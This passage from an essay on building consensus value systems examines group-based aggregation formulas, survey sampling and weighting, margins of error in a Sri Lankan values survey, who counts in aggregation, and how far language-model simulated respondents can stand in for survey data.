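The first statement would win a simple vote, but the second scores well above it under the formula because both groups support it. The formula is a Nash product with groups in place of individuals. Apart from the small correction, a group's size has no effect, so each member of the small group has much more influence than a member of the large one.

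This protects only the minorities that the algorithm finds. If eight members of a large group strongly object to a statement but vote like the rest of the group on everything else, the algorithm does not place them in a separate group, and their objection barely changes the score. A fixed threshold for accepting statements also becomes stricter as the algorithm finds more groups, since a statement with 70% support in every group scores about 0.49 with two groups and 0.24 with four.

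The method also leaves out the statements that are most informative about value weights. In the 2023 project, statements that put the common good above individual liberty, or liberty above the common good, did not get enough support from both groups. The resulting constitution contained principles that few people oppose but gave little guidance on how to trade one against another. This may be acceptable for an AI system that can often avoid taking sides, but a city has to pass a budget even if its residents disagree.

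In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people to rank possible responses to contested questions. It compared the rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and changed parts of the document as a result. Ranking concrete responses makes people choose between competing considerations, unlike voting on each principle separately.

### When everyone must share one decision

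Several value systems are most useful when different people can have different outcomes. A travel app can offer a business traveller the fastest route and a shopper the cheapest, so neither has to compromise. The app has little need to group its users, except to make a reasonable guess about what new users want before they have made any choices.

For the Dutch municipality, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest choosing different energy policies for different areas if most people in an area belong to the same group. But where participants lived explained very little of how they divided their points, so most areas probably contain a mixture of groups. One area's energy policy can also affect its neighbours, since a wind farm that one village wants may be in view of the next. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also mention marketing and electoral campaigns aimed at particular groups. These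 would be easier to carry out, but they would use people's values to persuade them rather than represent them.

European countries already make their own laws on divorce and parenthood, so each could use its own value system, which would fit it better than its bloc's. A bloc's consensus is useful only if the countries in it have to act together but the two blocs can decide differently.

If everyone must share one decision, somebody has to combine the groups' value systems, and the problem of aggregation returns. The division into groups can then change the result. Suppose 40 people give safety a weight of 0.2, while the weights of another 60 are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.8. A program can combine all 100 people directly. Or it can first find a consensus for each group, 0.2 and 0.65, and then combine the two with influence in proportion to group size:

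| Rule | All individuals at once | Groups first |
|---|---|---|
| Median ($p = 1$) | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Mean ($p = 2$) | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Midpoint ($p = \infty$) | 0.50 | 0.425 |

Dividing respondents into groups first makes no difference under the mean. Under the median, it gives the larger group everything it wants, whereas a median calculated directly across all respondents takes some account of how many people are on the other side. A designer who recognises a minority as a group to protect it could therefore leave it worse off. The midpoint moves towards the smaller group because group size has no effect on it.

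Decision-makers can score every option separately under each group's value system instead of merging the systems. If one option scores well for all the groups, they don't need to settle whose values count for more. If none does, the scores show which groups would lose from each option and by how much, so decision-makers can change the proposal or offer compensation before they choose. In the earlier example of the divided country, officials would see scores of -0.71 and 0.81 for the policy instead of an average of 0.05, and would know that approving it means overruling half the population.

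## Who is represented and how much each counts

A consensus value system can only represent people who are in the data or whom the data describe well. Whether it represents a city depends partly on how closely the sample resembles the city's population. It also depends on whether that population is the right one to survey, since even a perfect sample of adult residents leaves out their children and the people who live downstream.

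### Random samples, quotas and volunteers

In a probability sample, researchers draw people or addresses at random from a list that covers the population, so everyone has a known chance of selection. The European Social Survey does this for people over 15 in private households, whatever their nationality or language. Its samples therefore include non-citizens, but not prisoners or residents of care homes.

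A sample can also be skewed because some of the people selected refuse to take part. An interview takes about an hour, according to data.norge.no, Norway's public data catalogue. The European Social Survey sets a minimum target response rate of 70% in each country, so a country that just reaches it has no answers from 30% of the people it selected. Suppose 60% of those who answer call religion important, but only 40% of those who don't answer would have done so. At a 70% response rate, the true figure is 54%, so the survey's figure is 6 points too high. At a 30% response rate, it would be 14 points too high. The error is the non-response rate multiplied by the difference between the two groups, so a low response rate causes no error if both groups would give the same answers on average.

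A quota panel starts with people who have signed up to answer surveys, often for money. The survey company accepts respondents until it has the right number of women, pensioners, graduates and so on. The panel resembles the population on those characteristics, but within each quota the company takes whoever is available. The panel also has no response rate in the usual sense, because nobody drew a sample from the whole population.

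The Moral Machine used neither random selection nor quotas. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that most of its users were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Having over 1.3 million participants does not correct this. Suppose the public is evenly split on some dilemma and the volunteers' answers are off by 10 percentage points. A random sample of 25 people has a standard error of 10 points ($\sqrt{0.25/25}=0.10$), so on that question the million volunteers would be about as informative as 25 people drawn at random.

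### Post-stratification

Researchers can correct some of these imbalances afterwards with survey weights. A design weight corrects for unequal chances of selection. For example, if interviewers pick one adult per address, somebody who lives with three other adults is a quarter as likely to be picked as somebody who lives alone. Post-stratification weights make the sample match known population figures, such as those for age or education. The European Social Survey adds these later, and its announcement *Round 11 data now available* (2024) describes a first release with design weights only.

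Suppose a city asks 1,000 residents whether protecting the landscape should take priority over cheap energy:

| Age | Share of population | Share of sample | Weight | Say yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 45% | 25% | 1.80 | 70% |
| 40 and over | 55% | 75% | 0.73 | 40% |

The unweighted result is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 40% = 47.5%. Replacing the sample shares with the population shares gives 0.45 × 70% + 0.55 × 40% = 53.5%, so the landscape now has majority support. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because it relies heavily on the 250 younger respondents. By a standard approximation, the 1,000 weighted answers are about as precise as 824 unweighted ones.

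The calculation assumes that the young people who answered think like the young people who didn't. This assumption fails when people's attitudes affect whether they answer. Suppose exactly half of each age group wants a wind farm, but 30% of its supporters answer the survey and only 20% of its opponents do. Supporters then make up 60% of respondents in every age group, and weighting by age leaves the figure at 60%. To correct it, researchers would need to know how many people in the population support the wind farm, which is what they were trying to find out. Weighting by another variable, such as votes in the last election, would help to the extent that it correlates with support for the wind farm.

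Surveys of values seem especially prone to nonresponse bias. People who care about helping others are probably more willing to give an interviewer an hour. If so, these surveys would overestimate benevolence in every age group.

### Small groups in a Sri Lankan survey

Even a well-designed sample may contain very few members of a minority. Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026), in *LKValues*, ran an online survey in Sinhala, Tamil and English to find values that most Sri Lankans endorse, which they then used to train language models. They aimed for 385 respondents, the usual number for a margin of error of 5 points at 95% confidence, and got 205. The margin for a percentage is

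$$z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share who endorse the value, $n$ is the number of respondents and $z$ depends on the level of confidence. Muthugala and colleagues use 85% confidence ($z = 1.44$), which makes the margins look smaller than the conventional 95% ($z = 1.96$) would. For the value of belonging, the results were:

| Group | Respondents | Endorse belonging | Margin at 85% | Margin at 95% |
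|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 205 | 55.9% | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Women | 120 | 57.5% | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| Men | 85 | 54.1% | 7.8 | 10.5 |

The difference between women and men is well within these margins. Ethnic groups are a much harder case, because 162 of the respondents were Sinhalese and only three were Burghers, a small community of partly European descent. With three people, the only possible results are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. If one or two of them endorse a value, the formula gives a margin of about 39 points at 85% confidence. If all three do, it gives a margin of zero, which is clearly wrong for a sample of three.

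The margins of error also matter for deciding which values to include. Muthugala and colleagues kept a value if more than half of respondents endorsed it. Equality passed with 52.5% and wealth failed with 46.0%, but both had margins of about 5 points even at 85% confidence, so the true level of support for either could be on the other side of 50%.

Moreover, a margin of error accounts only for chance variation in who is sampled. The formula assumes random selection, but Muthugala and colleagues don't describe any. They also correct for the size of Sri Lanka's population, which has practically no effect with 205 respondents out of 21.8 million. They report that 7.9% of respondents endorsed anti-corruption, with a margin of 2.7 points, but that figure probably reflects the question more than Sri Lankans' views on corruption.

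An ordinary random sample would have to include about 38,400 interviews to give a margin of error of 5 points at 95% confidence for a group that makes up 1% of the population. It is cheaper to oversample, which means interviewing more members of the group than its share of the population would call for, then giving each of them a smaller weight in the national figures. The extra interviews still make the group's own figures more precise.

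### Borrowing information from other respondents

Multilevel regression with post-stratification, which the statisticians Gelman and Little described in 1997, tries to get more out of the interviews that researchers already have:

1. Researchers divide the population into cells, such as women under 40 with a degree in a particular district.
2. They fit a model that predicts each cell's answer from its characteristics, using everybody's responses. The fewer respondents a cell has, the more its estimate relies on people who resemble them.
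3. They multiply each estimate by the number of people in that cell according to the census, and add up the cells that make up the group of interest.

A simplified version of the second step is

$$\text{estimate}=m+\frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\bar y-m)$$

Here $m$ is the model's prediction for such people, $\bar y$ is the average answer of the $n$ respondents in the cell, $\tau^2$ is how much cells typically vary around their predictions, and $\sigma^2$ is how much individuals vary within a cell. Suppose the model predicts that 60% of a cell supports a policy, but 9 of its 10 respondents do. With $\tau = 0.10$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.24$, the fraction is 0.29 and the estimate is 69%. With 90 supporters among 100 respondents, the estimate would be 84%. If the cell with 10 respondents contains 3,000 people, and estimated support among the district's other 7,000 people is 50%, the estimate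 for the district is 0.3 × 69% + 0.7 × 50%, or about 56%.

This usually reduces error, but it makes an unusual minority look more like everyone else. If the 90% was right, the minority's value system is now 21 points too close to the majority's. An aggregation rule meant to protect outliers can do little for a group whose distinctive views have already been smoothed away. The method also shares ordinary post-stratification's weakness of assuming that people who answered think like the others in their cell.

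### People no survey reaches

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) calls the question of whose views count "standing" and distinguishes it from measurement and aggregation. Baum argues that designers cannot leave this question to the machine or to the people it consults, because any consultation requires a prior choice of who takes part. Women in the United States, for example, gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

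The sampling frame (the list from which researchers draw a sample) determines who has standing (whose values count) without much discussion. A national survey may include foreign residents, as the European Social Survey does, but it leaves out people across the border whose river the country pollutes. It also leaves out most children. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and Baum notes that young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people than older people are. Leaving children out may matter little where their parents' answers reflect their interests, but it could change the result on a question such as whether homosexual couples make good parents.

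Future people can't answer surveys. Researchers can ask living people how much they care about the future, but the answers vary greatly with the survey method. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which people's annual discount rates ranged from -6% to infinity. At a rate of 3%, €100 of flood damage in 50 years counts as about €23 today. At -6% it counts as about €2,200, and at an infinite rate it counts as nothing. The person who chooses the survey method could therefore determine whether a city builds a flood barrier.

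A proxy can try to state the views that an absent person would hold, but someone must then decide how much influence to give the proxy. If future people were weighted by their number, they could vastly outweigh the living, and decisions would then depend almost entirely on guesses about their values. A city could cap their influence at, say, 10%, but it would be hard to defend that number over 5% or 30%. Baum raises the same difficulty for animals, whose behaviour is observable but hard to translate into values, and for AI systems, which their owners could copy until they outnumbered everyone else.

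Some people would rather exclude those with cruel or antisocial values. Baum points out that somebody has to decide who those people are, and that ideas about madness, for instance, have changed greatly over the centuries. The power to define the group is also open to abuse. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum observes that a manipulator could even change who makes up society, through fertility policy or genocide.

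### Equal, population-based and stake-based influence

Once designers know who counts, they have to set the influence weights. Equal influence for every person is the obvious starting point, since it treats everyone's values as equally important and leaves little room for bargaining. When the members are countries, treating people equally requires weighting each country by its population. Switching from equal weights per country to population weights can change which value ranks first, as it did in the 34-country data.

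The case for giving countries equal influence is that they are political communities, and a large one shouldn't be able to dictate to several small ones. The US Senate follows this idea by giving every state two seats, whatever its population. Equal influence makes more sense when countries have to consent to a joint decision and could otherwise withdraw than when they are only convenient categories for averaging survey answers, as in the studies of European values.

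Both approaches ignore how much a decision affects each person. Suppose 1,000 people live next to a proposed wind farm and judge it at -0.8, while the other 99,000 people in the region judge it at 0.2. With equal influence, the average is 0.19 and the wind farm goes ahead. The neighbours could block it only if each had more than about 25 times the influence of anyone else. Bachmann and colleagues think that the weights of stakeholder groups may need to differ from one decision to the next, and that a democratic body, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, should set them. On a small scale, the WeBuildAI project let participants set such weights by dividing influence between stakeholder groups.

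However, stake-based weights may count the same thing twice. The neighbours' -0.8 is further from zero than the others' 0.2 presumably because the wind farm affects them more. If the scores already reflect how much people stand to lose, multiplying them by a stake exaggerates the difference. Stake-based weights are easier to justify where the answers don't measure intensity, as with votes or rankings, or where people with different stakes all give the most extreme answer. In Baum's example of extreme answers, one person thinks excessive pollution is absolutely wrong, and another thinks it is absolutely wrong to restrict how people drive. On a scale from -1 to 1, both have to answer 1 or -1, even if one of them would lose far more than the other.

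Stakes are also difficult to measure impartially. Distance from a turbine is easy to check, but it leaves out distant households whose electricity bills depend on the project. If people report their own stakes, they have an incentive to exaggerate.

### Correcting participatory budgets

Low turnout gives some people more influence than others, even if nobody intends it. Abia and colleagues would compensate for the 6.5% turnout in Paris by correcting the votes with a value system for the whole society. They rely on earlier work for the claim that this can largely satisfy both participants and non-participants.

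That work, *Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2023), supports a narrower conclusion. It covers Barcelona and Warsaw rather than Paris, and its value systems come from the cities' spending instead of a survey. The elected government stands in for people who didn't vote on the projects, so nobody measured whether those people were satisfied.

In Barcelona, each value's weight is its share of municipal spending. Social welfare has a weight of 0.195, ecology 0.119 and sport 0.014. A project's value score is the total weight of the values that match its category, so pedestrianising a street (social welfare) scores 0.195 and new changing rooms (sport) score 0.014. The program looks for sets of projects that fit the budget and do well on both total votes and total value score, and selects the one with the highest product of the two. Across Barcelona's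 ten districts, this set achieved on average 98.3% of the highest possible number of votes and 96.6% of the highest possible value score. In Warsaw, the figures were 97.3% and 96.5%.

These figures look less impressive beside the other ways of choosing projects. In the Sants district, the results were:

| How the projects are chosen | Projects | Votes, % of maximum | Value score, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
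| In order of votes until the money runs out (the actual result) | 5 | 60.4 | 24.0 |
| Highest total votes | 11 | 100 | 86.6 |
| Highest product of votes and value score | 11 | 98.2 | 90.5 |
| Highest value score | 11 | 85.9 | 100 |

Most of the improvement in the value score, from 24% to 86.6%, comes from choosing the combination with the most votes, which doesn't use the value system. The city's procedure spent most of the money on the four most popular projects, whereas the other selections fund more than twice as many. Total votes and the value score both grow with every project added, so a set of many cheap projects tends to do well on both. Using the value system changed one of the eleven projects, replacing a "superblock" with a pedestrianised street.

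Spending is also a doubtful measure of values. By this method, one pedestrianised street is worth as much as 14 sports projects because Barcelona spends little on sport. Residents may want a sports hall because the city has neglected sport. Serramia and colleagues mention surveys as another way to obtain the weights, and a survey of residents would address this problem.

A survey could also test the claim about satisfaction by showing participants and non-participants the allocations and asking which they prefer. A sample of 1,500 that mirrored Paris would contain about 98 participants and 1,402 non-participants. The margin of error at 95% confidence would be about 10 percentage points for participants and under 3 for non-participants.

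Even then, the correction would not give everyone equal influence. If the votes and the survey each determine half of the outcome, the 6.5% who voted share the first half among themselves and also appear in the survey, so each of them has about 16 times the influence of a non-participant. Some advantage may be fair because participants have looked at the actual proposals, but a city that adopts the scheme should decide how large that advantage should be.

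### Respondents simulated by language models

Researchers can fill gaps in a sample cheaply by describing a person or a population to a language model and asking how that person or population would answer. The results depend greatly on whether the target is a whole population, a group or an individual.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rates a simulator as worth $r$ respondents if its average squared error equals that of $r$ people drawn at random. Sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents on 961 questions from older surveys, and between 7 and 49 on 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, was about as accurate as a very small poll. It did worse for populations with less presence online and was worth 13 to 17 respondents on three collections of surveys that include Africa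 and Latin America.

Running the model more often doesn't help the way interviewing more people does, because the model keeps making the same mistakes. Different models also share most of those mistakes. On the older surveys, all sixteen models combined were worth only 25 respondents. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is a poor check on their accuracy.

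Simulators are much more useful in combination with real answers. For twenty demographic and political groups in a weekly US poll, Bang and colleagues obtained these results:

| Source of the estimate | Worth in members of the group |
|---|---|
| The real result for the whole population | 15 |
| Best model alone | 27 |
| Real overall result plus the difference the model predicts | 116 |
| Best model with the real overall result in its prompt | 163 |

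The method in the third row works by cancelling errors. Suppose 55% of the public really supports a policy, and the model predicts 50% for the public and 58% for women. Adding the predicted difference of 8 points to the real figure gives an estimate of 63% for women. If the model underestimates support by the same amount for the public and for women, the errors cancel. A conventional statistical model that pooled information across the groups, without a simulator, was worth only 16 respondents. Bang and colleagues couldn't test multilevel regression with post-stratification because it requires individual answers, which the pollster doesn't publish.

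These are impressive results for groups such as older voters or Republicans, whose opinions American media often discuss. There is little reason to expect the same for a small ethnic minority in a country with few published polls. Bang and colleagues recommend keeping full human samples for populations underrepresented online and for single high-stakes questions. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) also warns that synthetic answers may distort minority views and must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions.

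Predicting individuals is harder. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025), models matched a person's exact answer 28% to 41% of the time. With answers reduced to two categories, accuracy was 52% to 73%, and on religion it never exceeded 59%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 4, are now old, so current ones may do better.

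*ValueSim* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) turned up to 232 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey into a life story, then had a model predict that person's other answers. Accuracy was over 10% higher than with a method that looked up relevant answers, and it rose as the model received more information about the person. This could shorten a long questionnaire for people who have already answered most of it, but it can't help represent people who refused to take part, because it requires their answers to other questions.

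Representing a value system also takes more than accurate percentages for each question. If people who care strongly about security also interpret it differently from others, a program needs data on which answers tend to occur together. Bang and colleagues score each question separately and caution that simulators can distort the relationships between answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reviews earlier research that found simulated answers can also misrepresent how much people differ within a population or group.

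A simulator could be used to fill the gap in the Sri Lankan survey, which included only three Burghers. Bang and colleagues' formula for combining a simulator with real respondents weights the simulator by the number of respondents it is worth. If it were worth 15 Burghers, which is probably generous, the combined estimate would be as accurate as a sample of 18 people, with a margin of error of up to 23 percentage points at 95% confidence. The three real respondents would account for a sixth of that estimate, and the simulator's prediction for the rest.
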